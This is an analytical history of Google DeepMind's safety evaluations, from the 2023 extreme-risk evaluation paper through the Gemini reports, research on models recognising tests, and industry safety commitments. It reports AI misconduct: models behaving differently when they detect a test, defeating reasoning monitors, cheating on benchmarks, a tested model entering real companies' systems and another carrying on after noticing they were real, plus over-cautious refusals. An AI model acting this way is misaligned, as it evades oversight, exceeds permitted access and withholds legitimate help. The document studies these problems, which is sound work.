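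By extreme risks, the authors meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to society, such as the outbreak of a war between states. They set aside harm from models that do important jobs badly, which existing tests could largely cover, and harm that depends mainly on wider social and economic forces. They listed nine capabilities to test for:

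| Capability | What a model might do with it |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or plant subtle bugs while helping a programmer |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or talk them into things they would otherwise refuse to do |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
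| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help people build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to setbacks |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and behave differently in each case |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its computer environment, copy out its own weights, or earn money to pay for more computing power |

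Most of these abilities would help somebody gain influence or threaten security. Situational awareness is on the list because it would help a misaligned model evade its overseers. A model would not need every ability that a disaster requires, because a user might supply some and the model might hire people or use other AI systems for the rest.

As a simple rule for interpreting the results, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Evidence that a company's customers are trustworthy or that the model has behaved well so far doesn't change this classification. Such evidence matters only when the company argues for releasing the model anyway, which would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

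The rule sensibly makes developers cautious when they know little about a model's alignment. But it also means they need the most convincing alignment evaluations for their most capable models, which would be the best at defeating those evaluations.

### One model's path through the procedure

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that test results should affect whether developers train a model, whether they release it, what they tell outsiders about it, and how tightly they guard it.

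Before starting, the company tests the old model and several small experimental ones. The old model solves one in five graded hacking tasks, and the trend suggests that the new one will solve half. The company writes a risk assessment, decides to go ahead, and tightens security by isolating the computers, restricting the model's internet access, and requiring two people to approve any change to the system.

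The company repeats the tests at intervals during training. Halfway through, the new model is solving more tasks than forecast. It also hides a fault in a program it has written and denies that there is one. Under the proposal, the company should pause after a result this worrying. It can then investigate the cause, change the training, or settle for a smaller model. If it finds that one group of training tasks rewarded the model for concealing failures, removing those tasks deals with the cause, whereas training the model on the test itself might only teach it to pass.

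After training, a safety team that reports directly to the company's leaders tests the model again, and so do outside researchers and an independent auditor. The model's hacking skill would be enough for extreme harm, so the company has to treat it as highly dangerous, even though the model no longer hides faults in the tests. The company may decide not to release the model, or may start with a few customers and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. Shevlane and colleagues warned that even a restricted release could be too risky if a model was capable and badly aligned enough. They also thought a company might need to run these tests before its own engineers used such a model, since it could plant weaknesses in their code.

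Once the model is in use, the company monitors it, tests it again after any large update or when it gains access to new tools, and withdraws it if necessary. The company also tells other developers, and perhaps a regulator, about the training tasks that rewarded concealment, so that others don't repeat the mistake.

This procedure depends on judgement at the most important points. Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how many hacking tasks are too many or how much concealment should stop a training run. They also left open whether companies would have to act on the results or could treat them as advice. Google DeepMind and other companies later adopted their own thresholds.

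### Why alignment would be the hardest thing to test

Work on the capability tests had already begun. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help. At Google DeepMind, Mary Phuong was leading a project to measure manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

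"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicted that comprehensive alignment evaluations would be the hardest to build. Testers can show that a model is able to manipulate people by catching it doing so, but to show that it is safely aligned, they have to show that it will behave well across a huge range of situations, including ones they haven't thought of. A model might tell testers that it doesn't mind being shut down, but behave differently when it has a real chance to prevent it.

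The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how many tests it takes to rule out rare failures. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations the model will face in use, and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

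Even this reasoning works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it classifies as real use, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of tests, it has about a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. If it also correctly classifies all real use, it will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses, ten times the limit that the testers calculated.

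Shevlane and colleagues suggested several ways to learn more from each test. AI systems could write test cases, which would let developers cover many more situations. Testers could also concentrate on situations that are likely to expose a problem, for example with honeypots, in which a model seems to have a safe opportunity to misbehave. A better scientific account of how behaviour carries over from one setting to another would help developers predict how a model will behave in cases they can't test.

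"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also called for testers to examine a model's internals, to check that its goals were the intended ones and to detect when it misreported what it knew. For detecting misreports, the paper cited contrast-consistent search, a method developed by Burns and colleagues. Later in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, the paper's second author, co-wrote the study that found this method could pick up other features of a prompt instead of the model's knowledge.

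Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of test in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that July. He argued that observing a model's behaviour would probably be enough to measure its capabilities, but that measuring its alignment would probably require understanding how it works. A dishonest model can still give honest answers in a test, whereas no model can break into a computer in a test without knowing how.

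The difference is real, though a capability test can also mislead if the model does badly on purpose or the testers don't know how to bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more generally in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't show that it has no more. A model's failure on a hacking test would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than its success would be of danger.

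### How testing could mislead, or do harm itself

Shevlane and colleagues stated many of these weaknesses themselves. They called testing necessary but not sufficient, and named deceptive alignment as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Developers may also overlook what a model can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable. Developers also cannot always learn about a large model from smaller ones, because some abilities emerge only at a greater scale. The imaginary company's forecast of hacking skill could therefore be far too low.

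Good test results might also make companies overconfident. A developer whose models have passed many tests may release one it would otherwise have held back. Shevlane and colleagues listed this among the limits of testing, along with the shortage of outside organisations able to carry out audits.

Some of the hazards came from the tests themselves. Evidence that a model could help build a new weapon might encourage somebody to try building one, and someone could use a dataset made to measure a dangerous skill to train a model in that skill. Competitors might learn from the results that they were falling behind and spend less time on safety. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested that companies might share more about alignment problems than about capabilities, since information about alignment problems would reveal less about upcoming products.

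A developer could also ruin a test by training on it. Shevlane and colleagues compared doing this deliberately to Volkswagen's rigging of emissions tests, but it could also happen by accident if test questions ended up in a model's training data. They recommended keeping some tests private. That would not entirely solve the problem, because abandoning every model that fails still selects for models that pass, as it does in the alignment team's plan. The authors warned that, over many years, the whole field might come to favour training methods that produce deceptively aligned models.

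Finally, the tests might hurt people. In one test of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center had used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues imagined a much worse case, in which a badly run test of whether a model could spread itself ended with the model doing so. They asked testers to adopt safety protocols, though the paper was mostly about what a model might do after release.

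### Objections from readers

Readers on an online forum argued about whether such a scheme could work. The harshest critic thought it amounted to building things that might be extremely dangerous and then checking how dangerous they were. The critic argued that testing works as an audit of a product its makers already have good reason to trust, and that makers of ordinary software don't rely on it as their main assurance of safety. If an audit found that a model could cause a catastrophe, something would already have gone badly wrong.

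The critic also doubted that companies would give up a valuable model they had already paid for. A defender replied that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to improve its alignment and that Anthropic had held back Claude. The critic gave these delays some weight, but expected commercial pressure to grow and companies to become less disciplined. Another reader said that capability tests would come close to preventing dangerous training runs if they were strong enough and governments enforced them.

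This last reply is persuasive, but it relies on enforcement that did not exist in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models. The critic's objection therefore applies mainly to the voluntary version of the scheme, the version that companies could adopt at once.

The defender and the critic also disagreed about what the rule on highly dangerous models permits. The critic correctly said that the paper sets conditions for deploying such models and does not forbid it, whereas the defender understood that no users would get access to a model that evaluators found dangerous. The authors' first line of defence was to avoid training a model that was both dangerously capable and misaligned, but they allowed for the release of a dangerously capable model with strong enough safeguards. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much confidence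 an alignment evaluation can provide, and the authors expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build.

The two also disagreed about tests of a single model. The critic argued that users would connect the model to other tools and systems, giving it abilities that nobody had tested. The defender replied that evaluators were already giving models extra tools and training them to be better at dangerous tasks, to leave a margin for what users might do. This helps, but evaluators can allow only for combinations they think of, and Shevlane and colleagues had conceded that a model might one day use combinations that did not yet exist.

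### From a proposal to a working practice

Google DeepMind soon put the capability half of the proposal into practice. Its 2023 report on the Gemini models, *Gemini*, cites the paper for its definition of dangerous capabilities. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a pilot study that tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and the ability to reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported some early warning signs.

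Their pilot showed that a company could run such tests on its own leading models and publish the results. The researchers were measuring what the models could do, so the pilot did not settle whether the models were aligned. By 2025 Google DeepMind was comparing test results with fixed thresholds, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) places that model below all of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a future model might recognise that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. By 2025 researchers could measure how well models recognised tests, an ability they called evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models records of 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which.

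In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records in which a model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

Li and colleagues, who included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer tests and twelve models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and its newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.87. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), had found that larger models were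 also better at this. If the trend continues, alignment tests will become less informative as models become more capable, which is when developers will most need them.

These scores measure how well models can identify a test when asked. A model working on a task may never check whether it is being tested, so Li and colleagues treated their results as an upper limit on how well models would detect tests unprompted. They also found that the measurements were easy to distort. All the models tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use, so the choice of examples could change the ranking. The study's examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

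Other evidence suggests that models can distinguish tests from real use without being asked directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each case. The written reasoning of some models also includes remarks that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

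For safety testing, it matters most whether a model acts differently when it believes it is being tested, and there is some evidence that it does. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness of being tested. The model took more covert harmful actions when they suppressed that awareness and fewer when they increased it. Hobbhahn saw no clear remedy, because training a model to stop mentioning tests might only make it notice them silently.

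This evidence undermines the assumption behind the calculation with 3,000 tests, that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It doesn't show that current models behave well in tests in order to pursue other goals later. One reader later commented that most of the paper's recommendations had aged well, but that alignment evaluations could provide little evidence against catastrophic misalignment. The reader wrote that once a model had dangerous capabilities, developers should assume it was misaligned and rely on measures to control it. Google DeepMind's April 2025 approach moved partway in this direction by adding monitoring and access restrictions as a second line of defence.

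### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 some of those restrictions failed during testing. That May, a Gemini model working on an exercise about a fictional company gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercise was run by Irregular, an independent company that tests AI systems. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to a configuration mistake by Irregular. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents connected with Irregular's tests.

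Google said the model had believed the systems were part of the exercise and had stopped in each case before doing further damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company did not see this as the model acting against its training. That reading is defensible if the model's belief was sincere, since Rohin Shah had called a system misaligned only when it knowingly does something its designers would reject. According to the same article, Anthropic's model carried on after realising it was dealing with real companies, which is harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

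The Gemini case was nonetheless an example of the harm during testing that Shevlane and colleagues had warned about, and it revealed another problem with evaluation awareness. A model that mistakes real systems for part of a test may do things it would otherwise avoid, because it expects them to have no consequences. Researchers had worried mainly that a model would behave better when it thought it was being tested. Making tests realistic enough that models can't recognise them might make models more likely to confuse real systems with simulated ones, and testers would then have to rely even more on isolating the model properly.

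Shevlane and colleagues had recommended a structured process for reporting worrying test results to other developers, outside organisations or regulators. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Google thought that its safety checks had worked as intended and that it therefore did not need to announce the incident. The public learned of it in September from the *Wall Street Journal*.

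## The safety claims in the Gemini report

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini 1.0, the first flagship model from the merged laboratory, and published a technical report on it. *Gemini* has more authority than that year's plans and interviews because it is the company's own account of how it made a product safe. The alignment team and Legg had been concerned with AGI, while the Gemini team had the more modest problem of stopping a chatbot from inventing facts or giving dangerous advice. The report's four pages on this work include a few measurements and one phrase, "generalize well to larger models", that a reader could mistake for a prediction about AGI.

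### How the model reached release

Google began with impact assessments, which set out the benefits and harms it expected from the model. They covered factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risk and the representation of different groups, and staff updated them during development. Google also wrote model policies on subjects such as hate speech and harassment. Developers trained and tested the model against these policies, and the company used them to help decide whether the model was ready to launch.

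Developers tested the model throughout training and used the scores to improve it. A separate group ran "assurance evaluations", usually at the end of a milestone or training run, on data not used in training, and gave the developers only general findings. These evaluations included tests for dangerous capabilities. Partners outside Google designed and ran their own tests, partly on risks named in the commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July. Google's specialist staff also attacked the model to find new weaknesses.

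Keeping the assurance tests out of training addresses Shah's concern about training against a measure. But developers who keep changing a model until the separate group approves it are still selecting for models that pass the tests.

When a test exposed a fault, developers changed the training data or the tuning and tested again. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an interdisciplinary group that reviews projects against Google's AI Principles, gave feedback on the assessments, policies, tests and fixes. It also set evaluation targets in areas such as child safety. Google did not publish the targets or say whether the council could block a release.

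### Training for helpfulness, accuracy and safety together

Like InstructGPT, Gemini learned from example answers and then from RLHF. Its reward model had several "heads", meaning that one network gave separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. Google combined these in a weighted sum,

R = w₁h + w₂f + w₃s

where h, f and s are the three scores, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each one counts.

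Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take. A detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for factuality and 0.3 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. If all the weights are 1, the detailed answer wins by 2.0 to 1.9. If the safety weight is 2, the refusal wins by 2.9 to 2.3. Google did not publish its weights, but it described a related adjustment in which developers balanced the reward model's training data between cases where "I cannot help with that" should score higher and cases where a useful reply should.

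Separate scores make this trade-off easier to see and adjust, but the raters' judgements are no more reliable. An error that most raters miss can raise the factuality score as easily as it would raise a single overall score.

To reduce harmful text, the team listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. Policy experts and engineers wrote questions likely to provoke each type, and language models generated more from keywords. The team compared Gemini's answers side by side and created new training examples for areas where it did badly.

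A language model produced many of these examples. Developers gave it passages adapted from Google's content policies as a "constitution", which it used to revise draft answers and choose between candidates. The Gemini team described this method as "loosely inspired" by constitutional AI. Google described using the model's judgements only to prepare examples for supervised tuning, whereas Anthropic also used them to train a reward model.

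Six weeks earlier, Legg had said that ethicists and society should decide which principles a system applies. Google instead used its existing content policies. This was practical for a chatbot because the policies covered the content the company wanted to prevent, but Google had not written them as a general account of ethics.

### How much "a majority" tells

Google reported that the recipe mitigated "a majority of our identified text harm cases" in Gemini Pro, the middle of the model's three sizes, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. A majority could mean 51 per cent of those cases or 99 per cent, so the claim doesn't show how many remained after training.

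The team had found those cases with its own questions, then written training examples for the areas where the model failed. Google did not say whether it measured the improvement on new questions. The figure also could not cover harms that nobody had thought to look for, a gap that Sparrow's rules also had.

Whether a test detects a loss of helpfulness depends partly on its sample size. If raters compared 400 pairs of answers from before and after safety training, and each version won about half the time, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, so a modest loss could go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,600 comparisons. Google gave no sample size for its claim about helpfulness.

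### What the accuracy figures show

The figures for factual accuracy were much more informative. Google wanted Gemini to answer factual questions correctly from memory, to stay faithful to any source in the prompt, and to "hedge", or admit that it couldn't answer, when a question had no answer or rested on a false premise. Google compared the final Gemini Pro with a version that had gone through general instruction tuning but not the extra training for accuracy, which combined supervised examples with RLHF.

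| Measure | Without accuracy training | With accuracy training | Change in percentage points | Relative change | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers to factual questions | 7.9% | 3.4% | −4.5 | −57% | 3.4% |
| Answers attributable to the source provided | 40.2% | 59.7% | +19.5 | +49% | 40.3% |
| Correct hedging | 0% | 69.3% | +69.3 | Undefined, since the starting rate was zero | 30.7% |

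The improvements in inaccuracy and attribution are too large to explain by chance. Google gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of 7 to 9 per cent and 2.8 to 4.1 per cent for the two inaccuracy rates, and the intervals for attribution were also far apart. It gave no interval for hedging.

The final model still gave an inaccurate answer to about one factual question in 29. It did much worse when asked to answer using only a supplied article, with about four answers in ten failing the annotators' check for attribution. On questions that called for hedging, it failed to hedge correctly about three times in ten.

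The inaccuracy rate also doesn't show how many of the factual questions the model declined to answer, and Google did not report that number. A model can make fewer false statements by learning more facts, using the facts it has more reliably, or declining to answer when it is unsure. All three may be improvements, but a model that declines too often is not very useful.

Hassabis had told TIME that reinforcement learning might bring a tenfold improvement, but the Gemini report showed the error rate falling by a factor of 2.3. This result is not a fair test of his estimate, because it covers a single model and mixes two kinds of training. It does fit his view that a full solution would need something more. The Gemini team noted that its results did not include search or other tools.

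Human annotators checked the factual answers and the attributions. This setting was favourable for human feedback, because a patient person could find the right answer. As with Sparrow, the results show that targeted training can substantially reduce the errors people recognise, but they do not show whether it reduces the errors people miss.

Hallucination remained a problem for much stronger models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, the best result on a test of knowledge and hallucination by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

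### What generalised to larger models

Training a large model repeatedly to find the best mixture of examples would be very expensive, so the Gemini team experimented on smaller ones. For instance, developers could train one small model with one refusal for every ten helpful answers and another with one for every five, then see which better balanced helpfulness and safety. The sentence about generalisation refers to Google's finding in these experiments that the mixtures that worked for small models also worked for larger ones.

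This is a claim about scaling in a narrow sense. It is useful because small experiments would have been a poor guide to Ultra, the largest Gemini model, if the balance between helpfulness and harm had changed unpredictably with size. But Google did not give the sizes of the models it compared or say how closely their results matched.

People could judge the answers of both the small and the large models, so the comparison cannot settle the dispute over whether RLHF would scale to AGI, and the Gemini team did not suggest that it could.

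### What Google left out

Google reported no alignment evaluations, although the May 2023 paper had called for them. It said that testing for dangerous capabilities was under way, covering biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity, but gave no results. It did not give the outside testers' findings either.

Google's headline results came from Ultra, which had the best score on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but the figures for harmful text and factual accuracy came from Pro. Ultra was not yet generally available, and Google promised to add more detail before the model's general release.

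The Gemini team did not say whether its recipe would work for stronger systems. This omission does not imply confidence, since few readers would expect a report on a new chatbot to discuss the alignment of AGI. Google described using little of the alignment team's March plan in its main product: RLHF, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. It did not describe using debate, process-based feedback or interpretability, although the recipe for revising answers resembled the self-criticism that Shah had described.

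### The fuller account in 2024

Google had promised more detail on its safety work in an "upcoming report", and in 2024 it published this in several places. In March, Mary Phuong and colleagues described the dangerous capability tests. In April, Weidinger, Shevlane and colleagues shared lessons from testing Gemini in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. One lesson was that methods and institutions for dealing with present harms could also help with dangerous capabilities. They still described the field of safety evaluation as nascent. Google also greatly expanded the original report.

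The 2024 revision of *Gemini* filled one of the largest gaps by summarising the capability tests:

| Capability | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Solved various entry-level challenges, but struggled when a challenge needed longer exploration and planning |
| Persuasion and deception | Sometimes influenced or deceived people in conversation, with mixed results overall |
| Self-proliferation | Not close to succeeding at most of the difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources or improving itself |
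| Situational awareness | Generally failed to notice opportunities to alter its own computer environment unless given hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

The revision's list of safety evaluations still included no alignment evaluations.

The revised account of training is more useful for judging whether the methods would scale. Google wrote that it relied mostly on supervised tuning and RLHF to reduce safety risks in the model itself. It described RLHF as a continuing process in which reinforcement learning "pushes the boundaries" of the reward model while people collect new feedback to improve it. This is a sensible response to the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues had measured with fixed reward models, but each round needs people who can tell which of the new high-scoring answers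 are good.

Google also found that tuning the model on harmful text requests did not generalise to harmful requests that combined text with an image. A model might refuse a typed question about a dangerous activity but answer much the same question about a photograph. The team had to create separate examples for requests with images.

The team also had difficulty fixing how models handled harmful requests one pattern at a time, because it wanted to address each newly discovered pattern quickly but with a fix that worked on different requests. The team found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about the safety policies, so that they worked with the policies' concepts instead of individual examples. This difficulty and the team's response to it are small-scale versions of Legg's complaint about scattered corrections and his remedy. Google gave no figures for how much the reasoning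 helped.

On text-only requests, the larger model, Ultra, appeared about as safe as Pro. Medical advice and harassment still needed particular improvement, and medical advice had also been one of the persistent problems for Sparrow. Simple attacks had got early versions of Gemini to comply with requests involving violence, self-harm or dangerous substances, which Google said it addressed in later models.

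On questions designed to expose social stereotypes, the model's average bias stayed close to zero, and its accuracy on most such tests was near 99 per cent. Google suggested that greater ability might reduce some of these harms without special effort. This is a reasonable inference for questions with a correct answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find, but it would not apply to harms that greater ability makes easier to cause.

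Google also described its outside testing in more detail, though it did not publish the findings. Independent groups had several weeks with a December 2023 version of Ultra. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but they couldn't examine the model's weights or the version from before tuning, and they did most of their testing with safety filters switched on. Such testing can show much of what ordinary users will encounter, but less of what the model would do if the filters failed.

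In the revised passages on tuning, Google no longer claimed that it had mitigated a majority of identified harms or that the small-model results generalised well. It did not explain why, and may simply have rewritten the text.

### The images of people

The revision also includes an example of safer behaviour, in which a user asks for help with a credible-looking website claiming that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, Google's previous chatbot, writes the page. The better-trained Gemini calls the request "ethically questionable" and recommends reliable scientific sources, though it adds advice for anyone making a satirical page. Google labelled this reply "safer and more helpful", but a novelist who wanted the page for a character might disagree. Google soon faced a much more public case of misdirected caution.

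In February 2024 Google added image generation to the Gemini app. Users found that it inserted a range of ethnicities into historical scenes where this made no sense, including pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google paused its ability to generate images of people.

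Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to look alike. But the tuning had failed to account for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

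The episode is limited evidence about the recipe in the December report, because the pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2, and Raghavan did not say what kind of tuning had caused the problem. The content tests in the revised Gemini report would not have covered this feature, because they measured text answers to prompts that could include images or video.

Still, Google's explanation describes a familiar failure. A system that tries to show varied people and one that respects the context of a request would produce the same picture of football players, but different pictures of a historical army. If developers test mostly on requests like the first, they can't tell which behaviour the system has learned. The errors in these images were obvious to anyone, so Google could respond quickly.

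### Alignment tests in the later reports

Google's later safety reports covered much more of what the first one had left out, but they did not always appear on time. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed dangerous capabilities in four areas and "an exploratory approach for misalignment risk".

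By October 2026, Google's safety reporting covered misalignment separately and at length. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment, which covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach, and a separate assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. The report also covers deliberate underperformance on tests, outside testing in each area of misuse, and ways to monitor and restrict the model in use. Google concluded that the model was automating some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process.

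These topics are much closer to the alignment team's concerns of March 2023 than those in the original report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the report's 217 pages but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also complained that Google sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon's successor on 28 October. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google said that Carbon never cheated successfully on one coding benchmark and tried to in 0.4 per cent of cases. In coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80 per cent. That could leave one alert or hundreds, depending on how many Argon had set off, so the figure is somewhat vague, like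 the "majority" of harms in 2023. But in 2023 Google had published no measurements of this kind.

The Argon report also showed why such measurements are hard to interpret. According to thezvi, Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models, and evidence conflicted on how much this affected the results. Its written reasoning was readable by default, but when it had a motive to defeat monitoring of that reasoning, it often could, though it then performed somewhat worse on hard tasks. In one case Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software. It decided against this because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." Its developers wanted that decision, but the reason for it would not apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

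## Commitments to governments and rules for stopping

Google's Gemini report described a model the company had already decided to release. During 2023 the company and its leaders also made public statements, some at the request of governments, about models they had not yet built. Google DeepMind had several chances in these statements to name a point at which it would stop training a model.

### Signatures and voluntary promises

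On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hassabis and Legg, as well as Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and David Silver and Ian Goodfellow, two of its senior researchers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Anca Dragan, then a professor at Berkeley, who later led Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment.

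The signatures show that leaders at the top of the company were concerned about extinction, but they reveal little about what those leaders thought of RLHF. People could sign whether they expected RLHF to fail on AGI or thought it would probably work but considered even a small chance of failure worth attention. Signing did not commit anyone to any particular action.

In July Google joined six other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in making voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack new models before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to publish reports on significant new models. The commitments did not set any conditions under which a company would stop training.

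Google had acted on some of this by October. In *AI Safety Summit*, its response to a request from the British government, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that Google now paid outsiders who found faults in its AI systems as well as in its ordinary software. Google had also taken part in a public contest to break AI models at the DEF CON hacking convention.

Google founded the Frontier Model Forum in July with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop good safety practices, support research and standard tests, and help companies share information. By October its members were designing a process for telling each other about dangerous capabilities, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended in May. Google DeepMind said some members had already found worrying capabilities in one area of security, along with ways to reduce the risk, and could use these as a trial case. The forum was a voluntary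 industry body and had no authority to make a member stop training.

### What Google DeepMind told the British government

Britain's technology secretary wrote to the leading AI companies in September 2023, asking them to describe their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies published their answers on 27 October. The government released its own list of suggested practices the same day, including one it called responsible capability scaling. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that a company following this practice would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause.

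Much of what Google DeepMind described under the same heading was still at the stage of "exploring". Its established process began with a written assessment of a model's ethical and safety risks, which staff updated during development. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which later gave feedback on Gemini, used this assessment and the test results to recommend whether to continue developing or releasing the model. The company named no result that would oblige the council to recommend stopping. Google's AI Principles ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

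For future models, Google DeepMind was considering a system of risk categories, each with its own recommended safeguards:

1. Before training, staff would assign the model a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving some margin for error.
2. During training, they would check that the model was not significantly exceeding its forecast.
3. After training, they would apply the category's safeguards. A team that wanted to relax them would have to submit the model to an expert committee, which would look at the test results and other evidence.

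Safeguards for the riskier categories might include strict security, tracking every deployed version so the company could withdraw it, and an internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities.

A strength of this design is that safeguards apply by default and developers must justify loosening them. But Google DeepMind did not explain what it would do if a model in training far exceeded its forecast. It wrote that it might apply safeguards during training for some categories, and that it was "restrained and cautious" when evidence was scarce, which could mean a pause or just closer attention. It did not name a condition for halting training in its answer on capability scaling.

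Google DeepMind was more forthcoming about the limits of testing. It endorsed the May 2023 paper's call for tests of extreme risks and was developing them for biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and models' ability to copy and adapt themselves. But it warned that evaluations "should not be relied on as a failsafe", because abilities can appear suddenly and a measure becomes less reliable once developers aim at it. Some tests are also impractical or illegal to run in a real laboratory or on real customers. The company added that deciding how safe is safe enough is partly a value judgement, which someone has to make legitimately.

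RLHF came up twice, both times as an ordinary tool. Google used it to improve its chatbot Bard, and the company described it as a common way to get better data for fine-tuning. Google DeepMind did not say whether RLHF would be adequate for stronger systems, but it warned that "failures of alignment" might lead future models to take unintended harmful actions. It also mentioned research on interpretability and on aligning more advanced systems.

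OpenAI answered the same request more bluntly. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), it gave RLHF as an example of techniques that "will not work for superintelligence", because people will not be able to supervise such systems reliably.

### What would have made Anthropic or OpenAI stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies committed to specific responses if their models became dangerous enough.

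| Company | Trigger | Required response | Who decides |
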